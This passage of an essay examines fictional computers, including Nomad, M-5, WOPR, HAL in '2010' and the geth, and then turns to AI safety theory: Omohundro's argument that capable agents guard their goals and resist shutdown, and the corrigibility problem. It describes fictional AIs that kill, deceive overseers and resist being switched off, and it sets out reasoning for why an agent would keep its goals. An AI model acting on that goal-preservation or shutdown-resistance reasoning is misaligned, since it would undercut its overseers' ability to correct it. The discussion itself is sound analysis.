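The android Norman is harder to stop. The crew act out a scene with an invisible bomb, and when Norman objects that there was no explosion, Mudd says he lied. Kirk adds that everything Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then tells Norman, "I am lying." Norman reasons that if Mudd is lying, he is telling the truth, but he cannot be telling the truth if he always lies. Norman begs the humans to explain. In TrekCore's *I, Mudd Quotes*, Kirk answers, "I am not programmed to respond in that area." Norman's head smokes, and every android on the planet stops.

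Norman could have resolved the paradox. Kirk's claim that Mudd always lies is not paradoxical by itself, because it is simply false if Mudd has ever told Norman the truth. Mudd's statement that he is lying could also be false without contradiction. Lying means saying something one believes to be false in order to deceive, and Mudd is not trying to make Norman believe anything in particular. Logicians use a stricter version, "This sentence is false." Because the sentence states only that it is false, it is false if it is true and true if it is false.

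Later writers gave their machines some protection against paradoxes. In the *Doctor Who* serial "The Green Death" (1973), the Doctor tries a liar paradox on a computer called BOSS, which pretends to struggle with it while summoning security. The murderous Robot Santa in the cartoon *Futurama* has paradox-absorbing crumple zones.

### Why a paradox does not crash a real computer

Most programs don't check whether sentences are true, so a paradox doesn't stall them. A word processor, for example, just stores "This sentence is false." as 23 characters.

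A spreadsheet works out whether some statements are true. Suppose a user enters a formula that makes a cell's value the opposite of itself. If the cell is true, it has to become false, and then true again, so a program that followed the formula without checking for this would never finish. Common spreadsheet programs detect that the cell depends on itself and display a warning.

Some endless loops are harder to spot. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Engineers get round this by setting a time limit. Many machines have a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts the machine if the main program stops sending it a regular signal. A watchdog timer would have restarted Norman after a moment, perhaps erasing the question from his memory.

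A contradiction can cause a different kind of trouble in a program that reasons by classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics. Suppose Norman accepts both that Mudd is lying and that Mudd is not lying. It can then argue as follows:

1. Mudd is lying.
2. So either Mudd is lying or the *Enterprise* is made of cheese. (An "or" statement is true if at least one half of it is.)
3. But Mudd is not lying.
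4. So the *Enterprise* is made of cheese.

In classical logic, a contradiction makes it possible to prove any statement through valid steps. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. A machine that reasoned this way would not freeze like Norman, the android in the Star Trek episode "I, Mudd". It could prove both that it ought to release the crew and that it ought to kill them, so its proofs would not help it decide what to do.

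Programmers and logicians can contain the damage from a contradiction in several ways. A database can refuse a new entry that contradicts an old one, such as a second date of birth for the same person. Truth maintenance systems, which AI researchers developed in the 1970s, record the assumptions behind each conclusion. When a contradiction appears, the program traces it back to the assumptions that produced it and withdraws one. The obvious one for Norman to withdraw would be the assumption that Kirk, who is trying to escape, is telling the truth about Mudd.

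Paraconsistent logics change the rules, usually by blocking step 4. If a statement can be both true and false, step 2 might be true only because its first half is true, so denying that half doesn't prove the claim about cheese. The logician Alfred Tarski dealt with the liar sentence differently, by not letting a language describe the truth of its own sentences. Only a second language, one level up, can do that, so the paradox can't be stated.

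A language model treats the liar sentence as text to respond to. It does much the same amount of calculation for each fragment of its reply whether the subject is a paradox or a recipe. Its training text includes many discussions of the sentence, so it will usually name the paradox and explain Tarski's solution. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer and may repeat the same steps for a while, but developers limit how long they can continue. People have been trying to confuse voice assistants for years, and Rowland admits doing this with Apple's Siri.

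Real computers do crash on bad input, usually because of an oversight. In September 1997, a sailor on the US Navy cruiser *Yorktown* entered a zero in a database. A program tried to divide by it, and the failure spread through the ship's network until the engines stopped. Division by zero, like Mudd's sentence, has no answer. A check for zero in the code would have prevented the shutdown.

### Turning a goal against the machine

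Nomad follows Kirk's argument to the end and destroys itself because of the conclusion. By the time the *Enterprise* meets the probe, it has killed all four billion inhabitants of a star system, and it intends to do the same on Earth. Kirk's argument runs:

1. Nomad must sterilise whatever is in error, without exception.
2. Nomad mistook Kirk for its creator, Jackson Roykirk, who is dead.
3. Nomad did not notice its mistake.
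4. So Nomad is in error and must sterilise itself.

Kirk also counts Nomad's failure to sterilise itself as a third error, but by Nomad's standard one was enough.

Kirk reaches this argument after others have failed. *Star Trek the Original Series Rewatch The Changeling* (2015) describes him asking how an imperfect being could have created a perfect one. Nomad cannot answer, but the question doesn't stop it. Reactor's *The Changeling* reproduces the rest of the exchange, in which Kirk says that he made an error in creating Nomad, and Nomad replies that creating perfection is no error. Nomad can dismiss Kirk's claim as only his opinion, whereas the mistaken identity is a fact it can check.

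The reviewer Torie Atkinson asks in the same article why Nomad doesn't assume that Kirk, being imperfect, must be the one in error. It is a good question, because Kirk's argument undermines his own credibility. Nomad has made no mistake about his identity if he is the creator, and has no reason to take his word for anything if he is an ordinary "biological unit". It needs other evidence, which Kirk's medical file might have supplied. Nomad has recently read the file, but the script does not make the connection.

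Nomad could also accept that it is flawed and repair itself. It knows how, because earlier in the episode it brings the ship's dead engineer back to life and makes the engines more efficient. Reactor calls it disappointing that nobody suggests reprogramming the probe. In the first draft of the script, Kirk fed Nomad all the literature in the ship's computer, and the illogic destroyed it, much as illogic defeats Norman.

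Kirk's argument also depends on Nomad's goal being a rule that it must apply to everything it meets, including itself. If Nomad instead wanted to leave as little imperfection in the universe as possible, it would compare its own small flaw with those of all the species it had not yet reached, and destroy itself last.

M-5, the computer in "The Ultimate Computer", shuts down out of something closer to guilt. Starfleet, Kirk's service, installs it on the *Enterprise* to command the ship in a war game. It cannot tell the exercise from a real attack, and it kills 53 people on one starship and everyone aboard another, the *Excalibur*. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, who modelled it on his own mind, tries to reason with it first. He tells it that killing is wrong, but his appeal turns into a lament about his own career and he breaks down.

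Kirk asks M-5 why it must survive. It says that it has to protect people by taking over their dangerous work, and that it cannot murder, because murder breaks the laws of man and God. Kirk confronts it with the deaths of the *Excalibur*'s crew. M-5 agrees that it has murdered them and must die for it, and shuts itself down.

Myers and Atkinson (2010), in *Star Trek Re-Watch*, are surprised that logic works on such an illogical machine. The copied mind may explain this, because it gives M-5 a conscience that Kirk can appeal to. M-5 even has a defence, since it believed that the ships were attacking it, and courts do not treat killing in self-defence as murder. It raises this defence itself but then drops it and passes sentence on itself, as a person overwhelmed by remorse might.

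When M-5 shuts itself down out of remorse, it leaves the *Enterprise* drifting in front of starships that have permission to destroy it. Kirk keeps the shields down and hopes that their commander will understand, and the commander holds his fire. If he had fired, the shutdown would have led to the deaths of the people M-5 was built to protect. Myers and Atkinson also wonder why nobody thought of talking to M-5 before it attacked the other ships.

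In "The Return of the Archons", the computer Landru keeps a planet at peace by controlling its people's minds, for the good of what it calls the Body. Kirk and Spock tell Landru that the Body will die without creativity, so Landru is harming the Body. According to Reactor's *The Return of the Archons*, the computer accepts this and destroys itself. The dispute is about what Landru's goal means. Landru could have replied that the Body had survived for about 6,000 years in its care.

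Kirk's arguments rely on these fictional goals and don't change them, whether or not argument can change the goals of a real AI system. If he had persuaded Nomad that imperfection was acceptable, it would have had no reason to destroy itself or anyone else.

### Noughts and crosses in "WarGames"

WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, also keeps its goal, which is to win, but it survives. The US military gives it control of the nuclear missiles after many officers refuse to turn their launch keys in a surprise drill. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games, gets into WOPR by guessing that its designer, Stephen Falken, left his dead son's name as a password. David chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side.

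WOPR keeps playing after David disconnects. It feeds its commanders false reports of Soviet bombers, submarines and finally missiles, and they prepare to strike back. Falken persuades them to wait until they know whether the bases on the target list have been hit. The bases answer and report no damage. WOPR then starts searching for the launch codes to fire the missiles itself. The commanders cannot switch it off, because the missile silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of headquarters in an attack, and would launch.

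Falken had once tried and failed to teach WOPR that some contests are futile. Now he and David have it play tic-tac-toe, and David sets the number of players to zero so that it plays against itself. Every game ends in a draw. GamesRadar+'s *Perfectly summates the self destructive nature of war* describes how WOPR then runs through its war plans, from a Soviet first strike to oddities such as "Zaire Alliance", and reaches the result "Winner: None" each time. It concludes, "A strange game. The only winning move is not to play." It then gives up control of the missiles and suggests chess.

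In *WarGames*, David and Falken give WOPR a game that it can test for itself, so it reaches the conclusion through its own calculations and doesn't have to take anyone's word for it. Persuasion fails with QT-1, in Asimov's "Reason", because the robot can explain away everything people tell it.

Noughts and crosses is a good way to give WOPR the idea that a game may have no winner, because a computer can check all 255,168 ways to play it and prove that neither player can force a win. Nobody can check every possible war. WOPR only works through the plans it has, so the evidence that a war would have no winner has to come from those plans.

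Purdue cyberTAP's *War Games and Grim Warnings* objects to the ending of *WarGames*, arguing that a real computer would compare deaths or economic damage and declare one side the winner. This is a fair point about scoring. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1. If WOPR counts a war that ruins both sides as a draw, it scores 0, the same as for not playing, and has no reason to prefer peace. If it counts whichever side loses fewer people as the winner, it may look for a war that kills 100 million Americans and 150 million Russians. The ending works only if mutual ruin counts as a defeat for both sides, so Falken must have designed WOPR to score it that way.

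COVE's *John Badham, Dir., War Games (1983)* takes the film's lesson to be that the only way to win is to prevent war. WOPR concludes only that nuclear war is unwinnable. It never learns what it failed to understand at the start, that real missiles would kill real people, and it still calls the war a game when it gives the missiles back. A computer with only that reason to give up nuclear war might try again if somebody invented a reliable missile shield. The film ends before anyone has to decide whether to leave WOPR in charge. It later influenced American policy on computer security.

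### The bomb that learned to doubt

In John Carpenter's comedy *Dark Star*, a spaceship's crew has spent twenty years blowing up unstable planets with intelligent, talking bombs. Faults on the ship twice send Bomb 20 out of the bomb bay by mistake, and both times the ship's computer persuades it to go back, though it complains. The third time, the order is genuine, but the release mechanism jams, and the bomb refuses to disarm even though it is about to explode while still attached to the ship.

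The acting commander, Doolittle, consults his dead predecessor, whom the crew keep frozen and can still talk to, and is advised to teach the bomb phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the inside. Doolittle puts on a spacesuit, goes out to the bomb and asks how it knows that anything exists. The bomb answers that it knows it exists because it thinks, and that it knows about everything else through its sensors. Doolittle gets it to admit that it cannot prove its sensors report what is real.

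That includes the order to explode. The bomb objects that it has no proof the order was false, and Doolittle answers that it has no proof the order was correct either. His best point is that the bomb can explode only once, so it surely would not want to do so because of false data. If it waits, it can still explode later. The bomb returns to the bay to think.

Doolittle has won the debate by appealing to the bomb's goal, but he has given it no way to tell good data from bad. His argument gives the bomb equal reason to doubt an order to disarm. When another crewman, Pinback, speaks to the bomb, it tells him that he is false data and ignores him. It now believes that nothing exists except itself and the dark. It remembers that its purpose is to explode and announces "Let there be light," comparing itself to God at the creation.

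In *Dark Star*, Doolittle teaches the bomb to doubt what it perceives. Its desire to explode is not something it perceives, so the desire survives, and once the bomb stops believing in the outside world, it has nothing else to act on. A little more scepticism might have saved the ship, since the bomb could have doubted its purpose too.

### QT-1 cannot lose an argument

QT-1 in Asimov's "Reason" begins from the same certainty as the bomb, that it exists because it thinks. Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, the engineers from "Runaround", tell the robot that they assembled it from parts on a space station, but it finds this absurd. Humans are soft, need food and lose consciousness every night, whereas QT-1 is strong and never tires. It argues that no being can create something superior to itself, so humans cannot have created it.

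Kirk asked Nomad almost the same question, how something imperfect could have made something perfect, and Nomad had no answer. QT-1 answers that an imperfect maker could not have done so. The rest of the robot's religion follows from that premise, which resembles one René Descartes used in the seventeenth century to argue for God's existence. QT-1 reasons that something greater must have made it, and decides that its maker is the station's energy converter, which it calls the Master.

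The engineers try to persuade QT-1 with evidence. When they assemble another robot in front of it, QT-1 replies that they have only put together parts that the Master made. When they refer it to the station's books, it says that the Master provided those for humans, who are too limited to understand the truth. Each reply is silly, but none contradicts the others. People can protect almost any belief this way if they adjust enough of their other beliefs. Powell concludes that anyone can prove anything with logic by starting from the right assumptions.

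Powell realises that QT-1's false beliefs do not matter. The robot keeps the energy beam on target because it thinks that the Master wants the dials in balance. Powell suggests that the First Law still guides it to protect people on Earth, even though it does not believe Earth exists. He stops arguing and plans to have other robots of the same model trained on the station.

When replacements arrive for the two men, QT-1 thinks the men are leaving to die and feels sorry for them. They tell it they are going home to Earth. It decides that this illusion is good for them and that it will not try to talk them out of it.

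QT-1's faith is hard to attack partly because QT-1 expects no reward for it. In a 1989 episode of the British comedy *Red Dwarf*, the android Kryten defeats another android, Hudzen, by telling him that there is no silicon heaven, the afterlife that androids expect in return for serving humans. Hudzen cannot bear the idea and shuts down. Kryten is unharmed because he believes in silicon heaven and knows he is lying.

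### The Iron Giant chooses

In *The Iron Giant*, set in 1957, a huge robot falls from space near a small town in Maine, with a dent in its head and no memory of its purpose. A boy named Hogarth Hughes hides it and lends it his comics. The Giant dislikes its resemblance to an evil robot on one of the covers. It prefers Superman, who also came from space and uses his strength to help people. After hunters shoot a deer, Hogarth tells the Giant that guns kill and that killing is wrong.

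In *The Iron Giant*, the Giant's weapons activate when something threatens it. They first fire when a boy, Hogarth, points a toy gun at it in a game, and the blast nearly hits him. Later the army attacks, and the Giant believes the soldiers have killed Hogarth. It transforms into a heavily armed machine and starts destroying tanks. Hogarth, who was only unconscious, stands in front of it and tells it that it does not have to be a gun and can choose who it is, and the Giant folds its weapons away.

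In *The Iron Giant*, the Giant attacks because it thinks Hogarth is dead. The film presents Hogarth's words as what stops it, but seeing him alive might have been enough. A scene soon afterwards gives more evidence that his words mattered. A panicking government agent orders a nuclear missile strike on the Giant while it is in the middle of the town, and the Giant flies up to meet the missile and save everyone below. It remembers Hogarth telling it to choose, and it says, "Superman."

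Hogarth's plea gives the Giant no reason to choose Superman over the gun. It works because the Giant already wants to be good, after days of comics, games and talk about the deer, and its weapons are acting against that wish. Telling Nomad that it was free to be whatever it liked would not have changed it. Data had no wish to be good while his ethical program was off, and Geordi La Forge's pleas failed.

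The explosion blows the Giant apart. Months later its pieces are crawling across a glacier in Iceland towards its head, which opens its eyes.

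## Repair, erasure and the question of who comes back

The Iron Giant reassembles itself, but the film ends before showing how much of its mind survived the explosion. In *2010*, Clarke's 1982 sequel to *2001*, crew members repair HAL, the computer that killed four astronauts, test it for weeks and then trust it with their lives.

### Waking HAL

Nine years after Bowman disconnected HAL, the Soviet ship *Leonov* reaches the abandoned *Discovery* near Jupiter. Heywood Floyd, who oversaw the first mission, is aboard with the engineer Walter Curnow and HAL's designer, Dr Chandra. Chandra grieves for the computer but never thinks about the dead astronauts, and he refuses to call HAL's behaviour a malfunction.

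Before leaving Earth, Chandra asks HAL's twin, SAL 9000, to let him disconnect its higher functions and then reconnect them. He warns SAL of a very slight chance that its personality will change and that it will feel different, though "not necessarily better, or worse." SAL replies that it does not know what that means, and Chandra tells it not to worry, because it may not mean anything. SAL's puzzlement is reasonable, because a changed mind would have to judge the change with whatever faculties it had afterward.

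HAL recovers slowly in the novel. Chandra replaces its missing modules while it has no control over the ship, and he teaches it to speak again because the shutdown damaged its speech circuits. After a week it can fly a programmed course, but Clarke puts its intelligence quotient at about 50. Chandra also erases all its memories since the trouble started. Because HAL's memories are spread through its storage rather than ordered by date, he uses a program that searches for particular words and ideas and deletes what it finds. He admits that a few memories could have escaped because they were in transit during the search.

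Once fully awake, HAL denies that the antenna unit ever failed. When Chandra asks about the astronauts who went out to replace it, HAL says this cannot have happened, or it would remember. It asks where Frank and Dave are and whether the mission is complete. Chandra says the mission is complete and HAL has carried out its program. He promises to explain everything later, then switches off HAL's sight and hearing so that the crew can discuss it. The new crew is now keeping a much worse secret from HAL than the one HAL had to keep from its original crew, which caused its breakdown.

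The erasure removes the memory of the killings but not their cause. Chandra finds HAL's logic circuits in perfect condition and leaves them alone, so the same contradictory orders would presumably break it again. HAL could not recognise the warning signs, because it has forgotten them. Floyd trusts HAL mainly because he expects nobody to put it in that position again. He also has Curnow hide a blade in HAL's power cable, which Floyd can trigger with a remote control that looks like a calculator, and he keeps this from Chandra. In his report to Washington, he describes HAL as "on probation".

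The same report gives a new reason for HAL's false alarm about the antenna. HAL was paranoid about the people monitoring it from Earth and wanted to break the radio link. The report also complicates the question of blame. Clarke has Floyd write that the order for secrecy came from the President, and that his superiors overruled his written objections. Floyd feels guilty anyway, because he approved the plans. Some summaries instead say that he gave the order in the novel and that only the film clears him. In the 1984 film, the order bears his signature and he denies ever having seen it.

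HAL recovers much faster in the film. TV Tropes describes Chandra reinserting some of HAL's crystal memory cards and testing it, and HAL works normally from the start. Chandra still erases the bad memories. Mind Matters' *2010* (2026) notes that he soon finds the fault, and judges the film's explanation of it better than Clarke's. Chandra's explanation in the film, that HAL was told to lie "by people who find it easy to lie", is more memorable than the one in Floyd's report.

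### Whether to tell HAL the truth

Bowman, whom aliens have turned into a bodiless being, appears to Floyd and warns him that everyone must leave within fifteen days. The *Leonov* cannot get away that soon on its own fuel. Curnow suggests strapping the two ships together, burning *Discovery*'s fuel first and then abandoning it in orbit round Jupiter. HAL would be left aboard, with some unknown disaster on the way. HAL would also have to control both of *Discovery*'s engine burns. Small errors in the first would be easy to correct, but a mistake in the second, close to Jupiter, could kill everyone.

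The novel's crew argue about what to tell HAL. One of HAL's directives is to keep *Discovery* out of danger, so Chandra cannot predict how it will react. Sasha Kovalev, a Russian engineer, suggests not mentioning the danger. The captain, Tanya Orlova, wants Chandra to say that the ship is safe and that another mission will fetch it. When he objects that this is not true, she answers that they don't know it is false. Chandra insists on telling HAL everything they know "and then let him decide for himself." A younger colleague protests that HAL is only a machine. Chandra replies that everyone else is a machine too, and that the difference is a matter of degree.

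The mistake on the first voyage was making HAL deceive people. Under Orlova's plan, people would deceive HAL instead, and it would feel no conflict unless it found out. But its designers had made it curious so that it could run the mission alone if the crew died. It would probably ask why the plan had changed, and Chandra would have to keep lying to it.

Floyd settles the argument privately with Orlova and her husband Vasili, the navigator. Chandra can tell HAL the truth, and the first burn will show whether HAL is willing to cooperate. If HAL departs from the program at all, Floyd will cut its power and give them manual control in about half a second. They agree to lie to Chandra, who speaks for HAL, by telling him they are sorry they ever raised objections.

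HAL handles the first burn perfectly. It runs simulations of the second burn down to the last drop of fuel without comment, and Floyd wonders whether it has really understood. HAL eventually carries out the plan and lets the crew escape.

In the film, HAL doesn't learn the truth until the last few minutes. The crew lie to HAL about the danger, and it prepares for the burn. Then a black spot starts spreading across Jupiter, and HAL recommends stopping the countdown to study it. HAL believes it is on a scientific mission that is in no danger, so its advice is sensible. Chandra finally tells it that the crew will die if they stay and that *Discovery* may be destroyed if they go. HAL thanks him for telling it the truth and continues. It asks whether it will dream. When SAL asked the same question before the mission, Chandra said that of course it would, but he tells HAL he doesn't know.

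The film makes the better argument for honesty, because HAL has no reason to leave while it believes the lie, and the truth gives it one. The novel gives HAL longer to think and lets it act on what it knows, so its cooperation there is stronger evidence of what it wants. Floyd's hidden blade does not weaken this evidence if HAL knows nothing about it, because HAL then has no punishment to fear. Murderbot's colleagues could learn little from the good behaviour of a machine that did fear punishment.

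The blade limits HAL's freedom, because Floyd would not have let a refusal stand. HAL's consent is also informed only by what Chandra told it in the explanation he had promised. If HAL still believed the first mission had gone well, it would be agreeing to die for people who had hidden from it the most important fact of its life.

### Destroying or rewriting the heretics

Clarke never shows Chandra asking HAL's permission to erase part of its memory, though HAL might have agreed. In *Mass Effect 2*, a 2010 game by the Canadian studio BioWare, the player has to decide whether to change the minds of AIs that would certainly refuse.

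The geth are software minds that can share thoughts and move between robot bodies. A species called the quarians built them as labourers, tried to shut them down when they began asking questions about themselves, and lost the war that followed. Most geth now keep to themselves. A minority, whom the others call heretics, have allied with the Reapers, ancient machines that periodically wipe out every advanced civilisation. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the heretics have adapted a Reaper virus that would force the other geth to join their war.

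The player's character, Commander Shepard, reaches the heretics' space station with Legion, a single robot body that houses more than a thousand geth programs. Shepard and Legion can blow up the station or use the virus on the heretics, which will make them agree with the other geth. Legion explains that the virus introduces a tiny error into basic arithmetic, so a calculation that should give 1.33382 gives 1.33381. Every later step of reasoning starts from that error, and the geth end up with different beliefs about how to live, even though the virus hasn't refuted anything they thought before.

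RPG Site's *Should you rewrite or kill the Geth heretics* finds it striking that Legion hardly expresses an opinion on the fate of its own people. Legion asks Shepard to choose because its programs are almost evenly split, not because it is indifferent. The designers do take a side, since the game awards points for mercy and ruthlessness. Gamepur's *Should you rewrite or destroy the heretics in Mass Effect Legendary Edition* explains that rewriting is the merciful "Paragon" option because it saves the heretics' lives.

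The best reason to rewrite the heretics is that it saves their lives. They would keep most of what they have, including their skills and the company of other geth, and unlike dead heretics, they might change their minds again later. Geth also normally reach agreement by pooling their programs and comparing results, so a change of opinion from outside may disturb them less than it would a human. A weaker argument is that the heretics meant to do the same to everyone else. That makes it hard for them to complain, but it doesn't make using the virus decent.

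The best case for destroying the heretics starts from the fact that their convictions are their own. An enemy killed in battle keeps his beliefs to the end, but rewriting takes the heretics' beliefs away without giving them a reason they could examine or reject, and their approval afterwards will settle no more than Data's did. Rewriting also sets a precedent. Once the geth have used the virus to end one disagreement, the majority can use it to end the next, and in time there may be no minority left to notice a mistake.

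In *Spoiler Warning S4E48*, a post for a video series about games, Young says the choice depends on how the heretics came to their views. If the Reapers hacked them, he sees the virus as more like a patch that restores them to working order. If they reached different conclusions on their own, he would advise Legion to get rid of the virus for good, because even war would be better. Legion's account supports the second possibility. Legion says the Reapers offered the geth a future, and that the heretics accepted while the rest preferred to build their own.

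On those facts, Young has the stronger argument, but the game does not let Shepard disable the virus and leave the heretics alone. Shepard has only two options, so the case for rewriting depends on whether the heretics would survive it. If the geth that wake up afterwards are different individuals, Shepard has killed the heretics and given their bodies to their opponents.

### Mike stops answering

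Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) describes a failed restoration. Over the years, the owners of the computer that runs the Moon's penal colony attached more and more equipment to it, and at some point it became conscious. Only its repairman, Manuel O'Kelly Davis, notices. He names it Mike, after Sherlock Holmes's brother Mycroft, and teaches it about jokes. Mike helps Manuel and a few friends plan a revolution against the colony's rulers on Earth, and during the war it directs the catapult that throws rocks at the planet.

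Earth bombs the Moon in return and breaks many of Mike's connections. Engineers restore them after the Moon wins the war, and the computer does its routine work as before. But Mike never again answers when Manuel calls.

One of Manuel's theories is that Mike fell below the size at which it first became conscious, although the repairs should have corrected that. He also wonders whether a machine can be so frightened and hurt that it hides inside itself and refuses to respond, but he rejects this because Mike was never afraid. At the end of the book, he asks God, whom the colonists call by the Russian word *Bog*, whether a computer is one of His creatures.

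Chandra designed HAL and could test each part against a plan. Mike's mind arose by accident as the computer grew, so the engineers can restore the equipment without knowing which arrangement of it produced that mind. They can check the result only by calling Mike and waiting for an answer. Manuel's last theory is untestable for the same reason, since a silent Mike would look the same from outside as an absent one.

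### Memory, character and hardware

John Locke thought memory settled such questions. In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he argued that a person extends back as far as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions. Someone who irretrievably forgets part of their life is still the same human being who lived it, but not the same person. Locke pointed out that the law does not punish a sane man for what he did when mad, and concluded that it treats the two as different persons.

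This suits Chandra well. The HAL that wakes near Jupiter remembers leaving Earth but not killing anyone, so on Locke's view it is innocent. But the HAL that killed the crew also remembered leaving Earth. If memory makes each of them the same person as the HAL that left, they must also be the same person as each other, yet by Locke's test they are not. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made this objection in 1785. He imagined a boy who is flogged, a young officer who remembers the flogging and captures a flag, and an old general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging, all of them the same man at different ages.

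In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit avoided the contradiction by counting lasting intentions, beliefs and character traits, as well as memories, as connections between a person and their past. These connections come in degrees, and overlapping chains of them can link the general to the boy he was, even though he has forgotten the flogging. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. He thought that once people know how strongly two minds are connected, there is no further fact about whether they are the same.

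Suppose 1,000 connections link a heretic to its past, and the virus leaves 950 of them, mostly memories and skills, but replaces 50 convictions and plans. By a plain count, nearly all of the heretic survives. But other geth have many of the same skills, and the 50 lost connections are what made it a heretic. Parfit thought distinctive connections should carry more weight. If each of the 50 counted twenty times as much as an ordinary one, the heretic would lose just over half of what mattered.

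A third account bases identity on the body or brain. Bernard Williams gave a strong argument for it in "The Self and the Future" (1970). In his example, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that you need not worry because he will first wipe your memory and give you a different character. Williams thought most people would still be terrified, perhaps more so, which suggests they expect to experience the torture however much their minds have changed. He was less sure of his conclusion than the example suggests, because the same events can also be described as two people swapping bodies.

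| Account | HAL after Chandra's repairs | The heretics after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of memory (Locke) | The one that left Earth, but not the one that killed the crew | The same persons, as long as they remember having been heretics |
| Psychological connection by degrees (Parfit) | Almost everything survives except the memories Chandra erased | Most of each mind survives, but not what set it apart |
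| Physical continuity (Williams) | The same machine, including the one that killed the crew | The same hardware, although geth change bodies so often that this may mean little |

Mike is the hardest case for the physical account, because Manuel has lost his friend even though all the equipment is still there. HAL's fate in the novel raises the opposite problem. Bowman's alien masters take HAL's mind out of the computer and make it Bowman's bodiless companion before Jupiter turns into a star and destroys *Discovery*. If identity depended on hardware, HAL would have died with the ship, but readers are unlikely to think he did, since the companion knows what HAL knew.

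None of these accounts answers the crew's question of whether HAL is safe. Locke would call HAL innocent, but an innocent machine can still have the weakness that led to the killings. Parfit's approach comes closest because it focuses on HAL's current desires and reasoning, both of which closely resemble those of the computer that broke down.

### The self that the damage hid

People who call a machine "restored" usually assume more than continuity. They also assume that it had a true self, which the damage hid and the repair uncovered. *WALL-E* is a clear example. WALL-E loses its memories and personality during a repair, and they return when another robot, EVE, holds its hand. If the old parts had contained them, affection could not have put them back, so the story only makes sense if WALL-E's self was still there after the repair.

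Viewers find it natural to accept a repaired machine as the real one, and psychological research suggests that they do so mainly because it is kind again. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to say a character's true self had emerged when they approved of how the character had changed. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes those were. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015) found that relatives of people with dementia were most likely to feel they no longer knew the patient when the patient's moral character had changed. Memory loss made much less difference. Both studies examined how people judge one another, and neither shows that anyone has a true self.

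The assumption that a machine's earliest programming is its true self works badly for machines whose makers built in their first loyalty. The android in *Terminator 2* started out as a killer. If that was its true self, the rebels corrupted it, and restoring it would mean turning it against the boy it protects. The geth in *Mass Effect* started out as servants of the quarians. Reversing every change to their minds would undo the heretics' alliance with the Reapers, but it would also return all the geth to servitude, which few people other than quarians would consider a recovery.

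Young's test needs adjusting for the same reason. He asks whether someone else gave the heretics their beliefs, but every machine in these stories got its first beliefs from someone else. A better test is whether a machine has since been able to examine what its makers gave it, and has kept it or given it up for its own reasons. The heretics pass this test, and the virus would undo their choice. The *Terminator 2* android passes it late, if at all.

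HAL's earlier self is less authentic than Chandra believes. When HAL wakes, it says it has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, much as it told Bowman while he was disconnecting it. Its makers evidently intended it to feel that way. They also built it to process information "without distortion or concealment". Chandra's erasure violates that purpose because it leaves HAL insisting that a real event could not have happened. A computer with that purpose would probably have wanted to keep the record of what it had done.

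Chandra might defend the erasure as emergency treatment. Doctors treat patients who are too ill to consent, assuming they would agree. HAL was still far from its full intelligence, and the crew needed a pilot. That defence would not cover keeping the truth from HAL once it was well enough to ask. A doctor who saves someone's life this way is expected to tell them when they recover.

HAL can examine its loyalty only when Chandra tells it that helping the crew may destroy it. For the first time, it has both the facts and a decision to make, a chance its first crew never gave it. It chooses what its makers would have wanted, but anyone would predict that from their programming, so the choice cannot prove that the loyalty has become its own.

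## Fictional goals and persuasion compared with real AI

Chandra knows what HAL was built to want, can delete its memories of its malfunction, and can explain its situation to it. Most heroes in these stories have at least one of these advantages. The writers assume that a machine's goal is a sentence it can recite, that its failure is a departure from a sound original state, and that argument can restore that state. AI researchers have examined all three ideas, at first by reasoning about agents far more capable than any that existed, and more recently through experiments on language models.

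### Why a capable agent would guard its goal

The best-known theoretical argument appears in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives "unless explicitly counteracted". He gave a short version in a talk the same year and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

Omohundro's main example is a robot that only wants to play chess. If somebody offers to make it want draughts instead, the robot can foresee that it would spend its future playing draughts. It has to judge that future by its current goal, which gives no value to a future without chess, so it tries to prevent the change. It resists being switched off for the same reason, even if it has no fear of death or resentment of its owners. Omohundro also imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist suggests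 burning them. Such an agent would see a suggestion that might alter its goal as a kind of attack.

Telling the machine what goal its makers really intended would not make it adopt that goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that an agent can understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still have good reason to keep the one it has.

On this theory, people can persuade a machine about facts but can't argue it out of its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Nomad's defeat fits this theory because Kirk proves that it has made mistakes without challenging its goal. The Iron Giant's change of heart is harder to explain. A weapon trying to keep its goal would have had good reason to avoid Hogarth's comics. The film fits the theory only if destruction was never the Giant's goal and its guns work by reflex.

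Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that AI systems will try to keep their goals unchanged. A machine's goal might refer to the machine's own stored goal, or it might take up so much memory that deleting part of it is worthwhile. The third exception, more useful to a fictional hero, is that an agent might deliberately give itself a desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter them from attacking. It would change its goals because doing so served the old ones. Similarly, a machine that wanted to build things, and knew its crew would otherwise destroy it, could sincerely start to value the crew's safety. The crew would have to be able to inspect its goals, because otherwise it could just pretend to value their safety.

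Some famous villains fit the theory better than their reputations suggest. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user skluug disputes the common complaint that the *Terminator* films are about machines that hate people. According to dialogue in *Terminator 2*, the military network Skynet fights back because its operators panic and try to shut it down. skluug reads HAL similarly, as a machine that kills because disconnection would endanger the mission.

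*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, disputes the idea that existing AIs are already goal-seeking systems whose goals will always justify the means. An ordinary chess program supports the objection, since it only compares chess moves and cannot consider its off switch. Omohundro's conclusion depends on a system looking ahead in the wider world and having one stable goal there. People do not clearly fit that description either. They sometimes seem to change their values after an argument or a good book, though it is often hard to tell whether their values changed or one existing value outweighed another.

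### Designing a machine to accept correction

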